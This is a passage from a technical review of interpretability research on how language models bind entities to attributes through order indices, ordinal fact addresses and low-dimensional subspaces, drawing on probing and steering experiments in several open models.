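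It is harder to establish whether the model responds gradually along the direction. The model answers with a single token, so it must choose between separate objects even if the coordinate is continuous. The logit curves rise and fall over several steps, which suggests a graded response. But like Feng and Steinhardt's accuracy maps, they are averages over many texts, so they don't show whether the scores in a single text change gradually. The stepwise edit also uses only whole steps. Dai and colleagues later swept across a plane in much finer steps, but they applied the changes to objects in the text.

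In the same 2026 study, Dai and colleagues tested whether the positions are evenly spaced by replacing the order indices 1, 2, 3 and 4 with sequences such as 1, 3, 9 and 27. PLS could still predict the new numbers from the activations, though slightly less well. The researchers conclude that the activations preserve the order of the items but not exact numerical values.

The test can't show much about spacing. If four items were evenly spaced on a straight line, a linear prediction of 1, 3, 9 and 27 from their positions would account for 84 percent of the variation. With three components, a linear prediction can match any four numbers if the centres of the four clusters don't all lie in one plane. Assigning the numbers out of order, for example as 3, 1, 4 and 2, would be a better test. If PLS predicted these equally well, its success with the stretched sequences would not be evidence that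 the activations encode order.

### Limits of the 2024 study

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed activations only in the question, so they cannot say how the model encodes order while it reads the list, or how that information reaches the question. They also infer the change in binding from the model's answers, without observing how the order index and the binding label interact inside the model. In separate controls, they tested whether the direction merely encodes token position and whether it also appears when a text mentions objects and boxes without relating them.

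The texts are synthetic, and the model always names the object for a given box, never the box for a given object. The paper also notes that it does not analyse how the wording of the relation affects the subspace and has no theoretical account of why PCA finds it.

In the main experiments, each box contains one object, so a single number specifies what the model has to retrieve. In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested texts in which one box holds the first, third and sixth objects, so the activation at that box has to specify three places in the list. PLS needed more than 20 components to predict those places well, compared with a single direction in the simple lists.

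In their 2026 study, Dai and colleagues examined objects in the text instead of the question, and replaced the bare lists with short stories that a language model had rewritten from templates. They also looked for the code in real-world documents and could identify it in passages that resembled their training examples. They did not investigate how the model generates the subspace as it processes a text.

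## Order of mention, token position or the binding itself?

In a list that gives each person one country, a coordinate that increases from pair to pair could reflect token position, place among the names, place among the facts or the pair label, because all four change together. Researchers separate them by writing texts or editing activations so that one changes while another stays fixed. The table shows how to do this through wording alone, using words in place of tokens.

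| Text | Item | Word number | Place among names | Place among facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. | Bob | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| I see that Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. | Bob | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear. | Carol | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| An apple is here and Box E is elsewhere. There is a bell, and also Box F. | Box F | 17 | 2 | No fact links it to the bell |

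### Token position

Feng and Steinhardt tested token position without changing the text. The LLaMA and Pythia models they studied use rotary position embeddings. In each attention step, such a model rotates every query and key vector by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the score is

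(R_m W_Q x_m) · (R_n W_K x_n),

where R_m and R_n are the rotations. Position enters here, at every layer, and the model never adds it to the activations themselves. An experimenter can therefore replace R_n with the rotation for another position and leave the activation x_n as it was. Attention then treats the token as if it stood somewhere else.

Feng and Steinhardt used this to swap the positions of two names gradually, moving the first name one place later and the second one place earlier at each step. They then did the same with the two countries. If position tied Bob to Thailand, a full swap should have reversed the answers. Moving the names hardly changed the log probabilities. Moving the countries changed them slightly, because a country became a more likely answer when it moved later, whichever person the question named.

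They regard this drift as a bias. Rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens, and a later country is closer to the question. The scoring used in the label-swap experiment corrects for this bias, and giving all countries the same position also limits it. The label swap was the reverse of this test, and the answers changed when the labels were swapped and the positions stayed fixed.

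The distance between a name and its country doesn't seem to matter much either. In another of their tasks, one sentence lists both people and then both countries, using "respectively" to match them, so Bob is closer to Alice's country than to his own. Difference vectors measured on such sentences still work as labels in the original task.

The shift experiment shows that the model doesn't use apparent position to match names and countries when it reads the question, but the labels themselves could still derive from position. Feng and Steinhardt froze the activations after the model had computed them with every token in its original place. The model could have encoded "fifth token" in a label while reading the text, and changing the rotation later would not erase that.

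Dai and colleagues addressed this by changing the texts in three ways. In one set, they repeated a filler statement, such as that the PC is in Box Z, to push later boxes back. The box after two copies of the filler is the second distinct box in the text, while the box after one copy and a statement about another box is the third, at the same token position. When they compared boxes at the same position, they again found a direction along which the order index rises, much as in the original lists. However, at a given token position, a box with a higher order index always has fewer copies of the filler before it, so the direction could reflect the number of copies.

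In the second set they put filler words, ranging from "OK" to "There is no particular reason", before the whole list. This moves every box to a later token position without changing its order index. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank the examples identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The coordinate on the order direction correlates highly with the order index and hardly at all with the length of the prefix. But a prefix moves the list and the question together, so each box stays at the same distance from the question.

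In the third and most informative set, Dai and colleagues inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first pair, long enough to extend past where the original text ended. They then repeated the stepwise edit on the first box. If one step advanced the activation by a fixed number of tokens, it would land among the interjections and shouldn't lead the model to the second object. But the edit had much the same effect as in the original lists. This is evidence against both distance from the start and distance from the question as explanations, and it comes from the model's answers, not only from a correlation.

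### Order without a bond

In all these texts, the first box still holds the first object. To test whether the order direction depends on that relation, Dai and colleagues wrote texts that mention the same objects and boxes in the same order but never say that an object is in a box, similar to the last row of the table. They then compared each object's coordinate with that of its counterpart box. Each coordinate came from a question about the object or box it belonged to.

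The two coordinates correlate strongly in the ordinary lists and only slightly less in the unrelated texts. If the direction marked the binding between an object and its box, it should have had little to mark in the unrelated texts. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction primarily encodes order and may contain a little information about the relation. The unrelated texts also use more varied wording, which might explain part of the small drop in correlation.

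Another of their tests seems to point the other way. They tried to tell which object belonged to which box using only the distance between the two along the order direction. Each list had seven objects in seven, five, three or two boxes. They chose a distance threshold on one set of examples and applied it to another. The order direction did better than the other principal components in all four kinds of list.

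With seven boxes this is unsurprising, because matching by order and matching by binding give the same pairs. The result is harder to explain for the uneven lists. With three boxes, the fifth object is in the second box and the second object is not, so matching an object's place among the objects to a box's place among the boxes would often give the wrong pair. The coordinate must therefore contain more than two separate counts, perhaps where in the list each item occurs. Still, the test shows only that an experimenter can use the distance to recover pairs, and the model may not compare items this way.

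Order can be useful for binding even if it isn't the binding itself. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could work, based mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. According to the paper, the model gives each character, container and drink an order index within its own category. It then stores copies of the character's and container's indices at the drink's token, along with the drink's own index.

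Each index alone encodes only order, and the binding consists of the indices being together at one token. When the question names a character and a container, the model copies their indices to the end of the prompt. Attention then finds the drink token with matching copies and retrieves that drink's index, which the model uses to retrieve the drink.

An experiment by Prakash and colleagues shows that an order index can determine the answer. In the original story, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and has different drinks, and its right answer is tea, the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the last-token activation from the run on the second story into the run on the first. Copying it at intermediate layers changed the answer to beer, which is wrong for both questions but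 is the first drink in the original story. The copied activation must therefore have specified "first drink" and not yet "tea". Copying it at later layers changed the answer to tea.

Later work treats this general picture as established. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it a common finding that models align the order of entities with the order of attributes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) likewise attributes binding to an order signal that attention uses to find and copy the answer. If so, the items in Dai and colleagues' unrelated texts would still receive order indices, but the model would not store the indices of an object and a box together.

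### The ordinal addressing hypothesis

"First" and "second" can still refer to different things. Zhou proposes that a question leads the model to a fact by the fact's order of mention, and calls this the ordinal addressing hypothesis. It concerns the query state (the activation at the last token). Suppose a text C states several facts and a question q asks about the p-th of them. At some intermediate layer, the hypothesis holds that

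h(C, q) = c_C + a_p + ε.

Here h(C, q) is the query state, c_C is an offset common to all questions about this text, and ε is a small error. The vector a_p, the fact address, depends only on the order of mention p and is the same for every text. Under the hypothesis, the later layers also turn the state c_C + a_p into the content of the p-th fact in the current text.

In these terms, the ordinal vector from fact p to fact p′ is

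v(p→p′) = average of [h(C, q′) − h(C, q)] = a_p′ − a_p.

The average is over many texts, where q is a question about fact p and q′ is a question about fact p′. The offset c_C cancels within each text.

Suppose a text says that Ruby eats the tuna and then that Simon eats the guava. Asking about Simon instead of Ruby should change the state by a₂ − a₁, and the change should be the same for any other names and foods. If the text mentions Simon first, the change should be a₁ − a₂, because Simon is now in the first fact and Ruby in the second. A model that represented the question by the person in it would show the same change in both cases. The hypothesis also predicts that an ordinal vector should work in texts that were not used to compute it, and that the addresses lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

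Zhou tested the first two predictions on texts with two facts in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, all fine-tuned to follow instructions. Zhou measured the cosine between two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. On 64 new pairs of names, the average cosine with the ordinal vector is 0.93 in Qwen, 0.88 in Gemma and 0.92 in Llama. The cosine between the ordinal vectors for the two orders of the facts is −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85, respectively.

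The cosines have the same signs in eleven other models, though the reversal is much weaker in the version of Gemma-3-4B without instruction tuning, where the cosine is −0.44. The test can also give the opposite result. In a very early training checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, the cosine for reversed facts is +0.98, as expected if the model represents the question by the person.

One component of the change differs between texts that name a woman first and texts that name a man first, but it is small enough that the reversal remains clear.

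Zhou used texts with four facts to measure how well order of mention explains the query state. To remove the offset, Zhou subtracted each text's average over the four questions, then averaged what remained for each place in the order of mention. These four averages, used as templates for texts with other names, explain 66 percent of the variance in Qwen, 29 percent in Gemma and 49 percent in Llama, while templates averaged by person explain none.

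The comparison with person templates is less decisive than it looks, because the names change from one set of texts to the next and a template for "the third person on the name list" therefore averages over unrelated people. Zhou ran a fairer test in which the names and foods stay the same and only their order and pairing change. The named person still explains almost nothing at the layers studied, between −4 and 2 percent, where a negative value means the template predicts worse than no template. Order explains 64, 22 and 44 percent. In Gemma, however, the food the question asks for explains 43 percent, nearly twice as much as order, so the state at that layer already contains much of the answer.

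### Names or facts

In the texts so far, the second fact also has the second name. To separate the order of facts from the order of names, Zhou gave one fact two subjects, as in the third row of the first table. Carol is then the third person in the text but belongs to the second fact. Across 768 questions of this kind, the query state is closer to the template for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place in 99.2 percent of cases in Qwen and 96.2 percent in both Gemma and Llama.

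Steering the answer gives the same verdict. To move from Carol's fact to the fourth, one can add v(2→4), based on the order of facts, or v(3→4), based on the order of names. If Carol's question has the address a₂, the first edit gives

a₂ + (a₄ − a₂) = a₄,

which is the address of the fourth fact. The second gives a₂ + a₄ − a₃, which generally isn't the address of any fact. Across all such edits, vectors chosen by fact order produced the intended answer in 65 percent of cases in Qwen, 34 percent in Gemma and 12 percent in Llama. Vectors chosen by name order never produced the answer that name order predicts, and mostly left the original answer in place.

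A count of foods would fit these results as well as a count of facts, because each fact in Zhou's definition has exactly one content. Carol's pear, for example, is both the content of the second fact and the second food. A sentence such as "Alice eats the apple and the pear" could help to separate the two counts. A count of sentences is less likely, since the ordinal vectors also work, though less often, in paragraphs with unrelated sentences between the facts.

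To test whether the names alone could produce an ordinal vector, Zhou also computed directions from the question alone, from a bare list of the names followed by the question, and from the facts followed by the question. Zhou scaled them all to the same length and added them to the query state for a new text with facts. The table shows how often the model gave the answer at the intended place.

| Text used to compute the direction | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
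|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 71.3% | 41.7% | 10.3% |
| The names, in the order of the facts | 2.5% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| The names, in shuffled order | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| None (question alone) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the directions in the first row average 128 changes each and the others come from a single pair of questions. Lack of averaging can't explain the difference, because when Zhou replaced the query state with the model's own state for the other question about the same facts, without averaging, the intended answer appeared in 93 to 98 percent of cases. The contrast is weaker in Llama than in the other two models, since even the vector computed with the facts seldom works in this test. Names in the right order do slightly better than shuffled names in every model, so a little order information seems to reach the last token without any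 facts.

This result differs from that of Dai and colleagues, who found the order signal almost intact in pairs that the text did not relate, because the two studies examined different tokens. Dai and colleagues took the activation at the item in the question, such as the letter of the box. An order index can appear there as long as attention finds the earlier mention of the same letter, which it can do whether or not the text relates the box to anything. Zhou took the activation at the last token, after a question such as what Petra eats. A list of names contains no fact that answers this question, so an address has nothing to select.

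The texts and measures also differ. The unrelated texts still mention an object for every box, whereas Zhou's lists contain only names. A small but regular difference between early and late items can produce a high rank correlation without changing an answer, because it may be too weak or point in the wrong direction.

Both results make sense if a mentioned item has its own place in the order and a fact address forms only when the model matches a question to a fact. The explanation would also fit Prakash and colleagues' account, in which the model first gives items their order indices and later uses those indices to look up an answer. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Zhou tested it directly. One could test it by measuring both tokens on the same unrelated texts and checking whether either yields a vector that selects facts elsewhere.

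### Distance and relation in the query state

Dai and colleagues' position controls concern the item in the question, so they don't automatically apply to fact addresses. If all facts have the same length, the second fact is always the same distance from the question, and an ordinal vector might encode that distance rather than order. To separate the two, Zhou lengthened individual facts, put filler lines between them or placed a paragraph before the question, and applied vectors from texts with facts of equal length. When order and distance predicted different facts, the models chose the fact predicted by order more often than the one predicted by distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. They also chose the fact predicted by order more often when Zhou measured distance from the fact in the original question, by 61, 65 and 18 points.

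The relation could also be a confound. In another experiment, two people each eat one thing and carry another, making four facts. Zhou rearranged the facts and compared two ways of moving the question from one person to the other. In Qwen, a vector measured for the same two questions in the original arrangement gave the intended answer in only 9 percent of cases, while a vector chosen by the facts' new places gave it in 70 percent. The corresponding rates were 18 and 41 percent in Gemma, and 6 and 16 percent in Llama. Changing the relation instead of the person gave the same pattern in Qwen and Gemma, but hardly any edit worked in Llama.

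Ordinal vectors also point in similar directions whether the text says that people eat dishes, own animals, visit cities, have jobs, play instruments or play sports. Cosines between vectors for different relations range from 0.79 to 0.96, compared with 0.18 to 0.38 between vectors for different moves.

For facts such as "Alice loves Bob", Zhou finds that the query state reflects both the fact's place in the order of mention and which of the two people the question asks for. The questions "Whom does Alice love?" and "Who loves Bob?" concern the same fact but need different answers. Templates that combine the fact's place with the person asked for explain 82, 65 and 70 percent of the variance.

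Dai and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of count in stories that give each person several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. The activation at each attribute contains one index for the person and another for the relation, both numbered in order of introduction. When they shuffled the order of the second and third people's attributes, the overall layout of the activations stayed the same. Directions learned from the shuffled stories predicted the indices in the originals with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The relation index therefore seems to follow the order in which the story first introduces the relations, not just the order of the words.

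That index also reflects more than a count, since attributes under relations with similar meanings, such as hating and disliking a job, have similar representations in this subspace.

If the query state in Zhou's four-fact texts were the sum of separate indices for person and relation, changing both together would have the same effect as adding the two separate changes. Zhou finds a discrepancy between 51 and 59 percent of the length of the joint change. Fact addresses predict the direction of this discrepancy fairly well, with average cosines of 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46. The query state thus seems closer to a single sequence of facts than to a grid of people and relations, although the match is far from complete.

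Names also regain importance in longer lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts in which order, name and answer word lead to different answers. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. In the second text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. They copied the query state from the second text into the first. The model should then answer "jam" if it uses order, "ale" if it uses Ann's name and "pie" if it uses a direct pointer to the answer word. In lists of 20 groups, each with three items instead of two, order almost alone determines the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounts for only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour in the middle. Zhou's lists have at most eight facts, and most of the controls described here use four or fewer.

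## How many dimensions the code has and what shape it takes

A set of labels can be low-dimensional whether or not the distances between them reflect their order. The first, second and third labels might be evenly spaced on a straight line, where a single number locates each one and the second lies between the other two. They could instead lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The triangle needs only two dimensions, very few compared with the several thousand of the activation space, but its corners are all equally far apart, so the distances don't show which label comes second. An arrangement of equally distant points is called a regular simplex. With four labels it is a tetrahedron, and each further label adds one dimension.

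### Lines, simplexes and bent chains

The midpoint between labels 1 and 3 distinguishes a line from a simplex. On a line, the midpoint is label 2. In a simplex with edges of length 1, it is 0.5 from labels 1 and 3 and √3/2, or about 0.87, from label 2. If the model assigns each activation to the nearest label, the midpoint acts as label 2 on the line but is tied between labels 1 and 3 in the simplex.

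Many shapes lie between these extremes. Suppose label 2 is at distance 1 from both label 1 and label 3, and let θ be the angle at label 2. The midpoint between labels 1 and 3 is then cos(θ/2) from label 2 and sin(θ/2) from each of the other two.

| Angle at label 2 | Distance from midpoint to label 2 | Distance from midpoint to labels 1 and 3 | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° (line) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
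| 120° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.71 | Three-way tie |
| 60° (simplex) | 0.87 | 0.50 | Tie between 1 and 3 |

The midpoint works as label 2 whenever the angle is wider than a right angle. Labels can therefore behave like positions on a scale even if they lie on a bent chain.

A probe that predicts the order index can't distinguish these shapes. The points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equally far apart, yet the formula x + 2y + 3z gives them the values 1, 2 and 3. The formula 3x + y + 2z would give them the values 3, 1 and 2 just as accurately.

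The stepwise edits by Dai and colleagues (2024) are more informative than Feng and Steinhardt's blending experiment, which fits either shape. In this simplex, x + 2y + 3z changes fastest within the triangle's plane along the straight line from label 1 to label 3. An activation moving along that line from label 1 would never be closest to label 2. With seven labels, the answer would jump from the first object to the seventh, but in the experiment it moved through the objects in between. PCA also found order as a leading component in those activations without using the order index. The labels in a regular simplex vary equally in all the directions they span, so PCA would not have singled out order. Both results favour a chain, at least for the activation at the box's letter in the question.

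If the labels lay on a perfectly straight line, however, attention could not single out one in the middle. Suppose three names have labels −1, 0 and 1, their countries have the same labels, and the attention score is the product of the two. For the first person, the countries score 1, 0 and −1, so the first country scores highest. For the third person, the third country scores highest, but for the second person, all three score 0. Any score of the form uᵀMv has this problem, because along a straight line it can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant.

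Placing the labels on an arc solves the problem. If they lie on a circle at −45°, 0° and 45°, the second person's scores are 0.71, 1 and 0.71, so the right country gets the highest score. Two dimensions are enough for any number of labels on an arc, although neighbours get closer together as the number grows. The model may also produce the arc itself. Before each attention step, it rescales every activation to a standard size, which turns a straight row of points into an arc if the row doesn't pass through the origin.

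### Why n labels span at most n − 1 dimensions

Take any four labels and subtract the first from each of the others. The three resulting vectors are enough to build every other difference. For example,

b(4) − b(2) = [b(4) − b(1)] − [b(2) − b(1)].

The differences among four labels therefore span at most three dimensions, and those among n labels span at most n − 1. This is true of any n points, even random ones. Experimenters can measure only differences between labels, so the limit applies to everything they measure.

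We therefore learn nothing about the model from the fact that four labels span three dimensions. To be informative, a claim of "low rank", meaning that a set of vectors spans few dimensions, has to include a further finding. For example, the number of dimensions might stay well below n − 1 as the list grows. The changes in individual texts, and not just their averages, might stay within the subspace, or one subspace might work for texts with new names.

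Zhou tested how well individual changes in new texts fit a subspace computed from other texts. The fact addresses came from four-fact lists with 16 sets of names and foods. Zhou then took 128 texts with new names and foods and measured how the query state changed between each pair of questions, which gave 768 changes. For each change Δ, the share inside the subspace is

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

where PΔ is the part of Δ that lies in the subspace. The table gives the average shares.

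| Three-dimensional subspace | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanned by the four fact addresses | 69% | 33% | 52% |
| Best possible for these 768 changes | 70% | 41% | 60% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The random subspace is a weak baseline because it holds on average only 3/d of the change, where d, the number of dimensions in the activation, is between 2,560 and 4,096 in these models. The middle row is a better comparison because Zhou chose that subspace using the test changes. The fact addresses come from other texts and still do nearly as well, especially in Qwen, which is good evidence that different texts share the subspace.

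The middle row also shows that the individual changes are not three-dimensional. In Gemma, even the best three-dimensional subspace leaves out 59 percent of their squared length. Part of the remainder is probably the answer itself, since the food the question asks for already accounts for much of Gemma's query state at this layer. The shares are of squared length, so a share of 33 percent means the part inside the subspace is about 57 percent as long as the whole change.

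Zhou also measured how closely ordinal vectors add up. If the average changes from fact 1 to fact 2, from fact 2 to fact 4 and from fact 1 to fact 4 all came from the same texts, the first two would always add up to the third. Zhou therefore computed each average from a different set of names and foods. The cosine between the sum of the first two changes and the direct change from fact 1 to fact 4 was 0.99 in Qwen, 0.97 in Gemma and 0.98 in Llama. The difference between the sum and the direct change was 15, 23 and 18 percent of the direct change's length. When Zhou scrambled the order labels, the cosine fell to −0.09.

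Because the three averages share no names or foods, the test shows that the addresses stay nearly the same from one set of texts to another. It can't show what shape the addresses form, because steps between the corners of a simplex add up just as exactly as steps along a line, and the test doesn't require the step from fact 1 to fact 2 to equal the step from fact 2 to fact 3.

### Shape in longer lists

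The addresses of eight facts can span up to seven dimensions. Zhou finds that the first two principal components hold 58 percent of the variance among these addresses in Qwen, 84 percent in Gemma and 77 percent in Llama. If the addresses lay on a straight line, one component would hold all the variance. If they formed a regular simplex, the variance would be equal in all seven directions, and two components would hold 2/7, or 29 percent. The measured addresses are between these extremes, and Zhou describes them as an ordered chain.

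Some of this concentration comes from uneven spacing. Later addresses lie closer together, so the wide gaps between the early ones contribute most of the variance. A simplex with some very short edges could also give two components a large share of the variance.

The angles between steps rule out a straight line more clearly. In the four-fact lists, ordinal vectors for different moves have average cosines of 0.18 to 0.38. On a line, all forward moves would point the same way and have a cosine of 1. In a regular tetrahedron, the average is 0.13 for forward moves, or 0.40 using the absolute values of the cosines. By this measure, the four fact addresses look more like a tetrahedron than a line.

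The code in the query state at the last token may therefore be more spread out than the code at the box's letter in the question, where Dai and colleagues found their order direction in 2024. No one has compared the shapes of the two codes in the same model on the same texts.

One causal result suggests that a model can encode n labels in fewer than n − 1 dimensions. In jackransome's prompts about up to six people, the labels could span five dimensions, but edits in a trained three-dimensional subspace switched most answers. However, such edits may work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

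Larger models, which usually have more dimensions in their activations, don't always keep more pairs apart. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave 30 open models lists of pairs followed by filler text and a question. They recorded the number of pairs at which accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and single-pair accuracy. That number stayed between 3 and 6 in the Pythia family, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-3B reached 24, the highest value the test could record. In a finer measurement on models of up to 3 billion parameters, however, larger models tended to keep more pairs apart. Both comparisons concern parameter count and training recipe, not the number of dimensions, so they provide little evidence about what limits a model's capacity.

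### A subspace from second derivatives

Averaged activations can reveal only the labels that occur in the texts used to compute them. Feng and colleagues wanted a subspace that reflects how the model compares labels, including labels that their texts don't contain.

Their measure of binding strength, F(x, y), is the model's average probability of the correct country after they have erased the labels of two pairs and then shifted the names apart along x and the countries apart along y. For small shifts,

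F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy.

The entry of H in row i and column j is the second derivative ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ. It measures how much a small shift of the names along dimension i changes the effect of a small shift of the countries along dimension j. Tulu-2-13b's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so H has about 26 million entries. Feng and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by applying the same x and y at all 40 layers, scaled to the typical size of the activations at each layer.

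A singular value decomposition then separates H into pairs of matching directions. It writes the matrix as

H = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each u is a direction for names, each v is a direction for countries, and the strengths σ run from largest to smallest. The formula for binding strength becomes

F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + σ₁(u₁·x)(v₁·y) + σ₂(u₂·x)(v₂·y) + ….

Suppose there are three dimensions, the u and v directions are the three axes, and the strengths are 2, 1 and 0. For x = (0.3, 0, 5) and y = (0.4, 0.2, −7), the estimate is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.74. The second term is zero because only the countries move along the second axis. The large values on the third axis have no effect because its strength is zero. Keeping the k strongest pairs of directions gives a k-dimensional subspace for names and another for countries.

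The same decomposition yields a similarity measure for any two tokens s and t:

d(s, t) = σ₁²(u₁·Z_s)(u₁·Z_t) + … + σ_k²(u_k·Z_s)(u_k·Z_t),

where Z_s and Z_t are the activations at layer 15. The measure should be high when the two tokens have matching labels. It uses the name directions u for both tokens, even when one of them is a country. Feng and colleagues chose this because they think that a name and its country have the same label at about layer 15 and that the country's label changes in later layers.

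The swap test on texts with three pairs sets both a lower and an upper limit on k. The top 50 directions were enough in this test, and Feng and colleagues scored each swap by the lowest accuracy among the three people. If k is too small, the swap moves only part of each label, and if k is too large, it moves the names or countries along with their labels, so the pairs stay the same. Random subspaces failed at every size, because any that were large enough to contain the labels also contained the names or countries.

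Three labels on one side need only two dimensions, so 50 is not the number of dimensions the labels in these texts occupy. The subspace may have room for labels that appear only in other texts. It may also have to cover different directions at different layers, because Feng and colleagues used one x for all layers.

The choice of directions matters more than their number. Feng and colleagues correctly recovered all six facts about two people from the activations in 97 percent of simple texts when they used their similarity measure, but never when they used a 50-dimensional subspace that a search procedure had trained to swap two labels.

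The 50 directions also seem to mix binding with order. In one test, the text introduces Alice and Bob as friends and then states that "the latter" lives in Germany and "the former" in France. Matching names to countries by order would give the wrong pairs every time, and random matching would give the right pairs 25 percent of the time. The similarity measure got both pairs right in 44 percent of texts. In most of the others, it assigned both countries to the same person. When Feng and colleagues required each person to have a different country, the success rate rose to 76 percent. The measure thus contains information about who lives where, but order biases it towards the wrong answer.

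### The grid of entities and relations

When each person has several attributes, labelling an attribute with two indices may be more natural than using its place in a single list. Dai and colleagues (2026) used short stories in which three people or things have four attributes each. One story gives Brad, Gary and James a birthplace, a current home, a city they love and a city they dislike. Each of the twelve cities has an entity index from 1 to 3 and a relation index from 1 to 4. Gary's current home, for example, has the indices (2, 2).

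PLS predicted both indices nearly perfectly from the layer 15 activations at the attributes in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The data covered five subject areas with 1,000 stories each. The predictions needed only 2 to 5 components, and further components added little. Plotted on the first two components, the activations form a rough grid, with the entity index changing along one direction and the relation index along another.

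Twelve cells could span up to eleven dimensions, so a code with five or fewer would be compact. But the number of PLS components is only the number of directions needed to predict two indices, and the cells themselves may occupy more. For example, the cells could be the twelve corners of a regular simplex, which spans all eleven dimensions. Two linear formulas can assign any pair of indices to each corner, just as x + 2y + 3z numbers the corners of the triangle (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) as 1, 2 and 3. Projecting the simplex onto the two corresponding directions would then produce a perfect grid.

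Measuring how much of the variance among the twelve cell centres lies in the plane would distinguish these cases. The share would be 100 percent for a flat grid and 2/11, or about 18 percent, for a regular simplex. Dai and colleagues report how accurately PLS predicts the indices, which doesn't distinguish them.

The number of components also depends on the texts and the purpose. The simplest stories have only four attributes, with indices (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 4). The two indices correlate at 0.94, and a single component predicts both well. For the full stories, Dai and colleagues used two components to draw maps, four to compare relations, five to steer answers and fifteen to test whether one kind of story predicts another. Twelve cell centres can't span fifteen dimensions, so some of the fifteen components must reflect other differences between activations.

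### Testing for a grid without a projection

In a true grid, moving from one person to another changes the activation in the same way for every relation. Changing both the person and the relation therefore changes the activation by the sum of the two separate changes. One can test this in the full activation space, without choosing directions that predict the indices.

Zhou's experiments include two such tests on the query state. In texts with three facts such as "Alice loves Bob", a question can ask for either person in any of the three facts, which makes six combinations. An additive template, with one part for the fact and one for the person asked for, needs only three dimensions, whereas six unrelated averages could need five. The additive template explains 77, 58 and 63 percent of the variance in Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Separate averages for the six combinations explain only slightly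 more, at 82, 65 and 70 percent, so the six averages lie close to a grid.

The result is different when two people each eat one thing and carry another. Zhou tried to steer the model to the answer for the other person and the other relation, using either the measured joint change or the sum of the two separate changes. The joint change gave the intended answer in 69, 57 and 26 percent of cases, compared with 44, 44 and 19 percent for the sum. Rescaling the sum to the length of the joint change made it work less well, so the sum's length wasn't the problem. These results agree with Zhou's measurements, which show that the separate changes don't sum to the joint change.

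These results concern the last token of the prompt, while the grid that Dai and colleagues found concerns the attributes in the text, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But the results show that a text with two indices doesn't have to produce a two-dimensional grid everywhere in the model.

### Sweeping across the cells

Dai and colleagues tested whether the plane affects the model's answers by moving attribute activations within it and observing the scores. They never named the relation in their questions. In one, they told the model, in effect, that Sean goes with Perm and asked what goes with Jose. Perm is where Sean lives now, so the right answer is Berlin, where Jose lives now.

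They sampled 10,000 points across the plane and edited the activation at "Berlin" in the story with the formula

h* = h + αWᵀ(p − Wh).

Here W extracts the coordinates of the activation h, p is the target point, and α scales the edit. They recorded the score of "Berlin" for each target and repeated the procedure for every attribute in 50 stories. Each attribute's score has a smooth peak near the centre of its own cell. Along either index direction, one attribute's score falls as its neighbour's rises. The borders between cells are where the highest-scoring attribute changes.

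The edit is zero when the target is the activation's original position, and it grows with distance. If every shift in this plane made the attribute harder to retrieve, that alone would make its score peak in its home cell, and the borders would appear wherever one attribute's score fell below another's. The sweep is good evidence that the plane matters and that the response to a shift is gradual, but it doesn't establish that "Berlin" would become the answer to another question if its activation moved into another cell.

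The printed value of α, −0.4, adds to the uncertainty because in Dai and colleagues' formula it pushes the activation away from the target instead of towards it. The peaks would still appear in the home cells, because the edit is zero there with either sign. But the maps would not show the scores the model gives when the activation is at each point.

Their steering experiments provide better evidence that neighbouring cells have the right meaning. When they used five components to shift the entity or relation index by one at a token in the question, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer with the new index rose.

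Dai and colleagues conclude that two dimensions are not always enough to separate the cells. In Qwen3-8B's two-dimensional map for stories about families and colleagues, the cell for the third person's spouse is missing, and several score curves overlap there.

In both models, disturbing activations along the plane lowers accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions hardly lowers it. The random disturbance also leaves the activations' positions in the plane almost unchanged. This control supports the plane's importance by showing that the harm depends on which directions are disturbed. It can't exclude that other directions outside the plane matter too.

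### Similar relations lie close together

If the relation index recorded only order, the meaning of the relations would make no difference to the grid. Dai and colleagues tested this with stories in which people have four jobs each, always in places 1 to 4, and changed which relations resemble each other:

| Version | Relations in order |
|---|---|
| Two and two | Works as, serves as; hates being, dislikes being |
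| One and three | Is; feels frustrated as, hates being, finds no joy in being |
| Three and one | Works as, serves as, takes on the role of; dislikes being |

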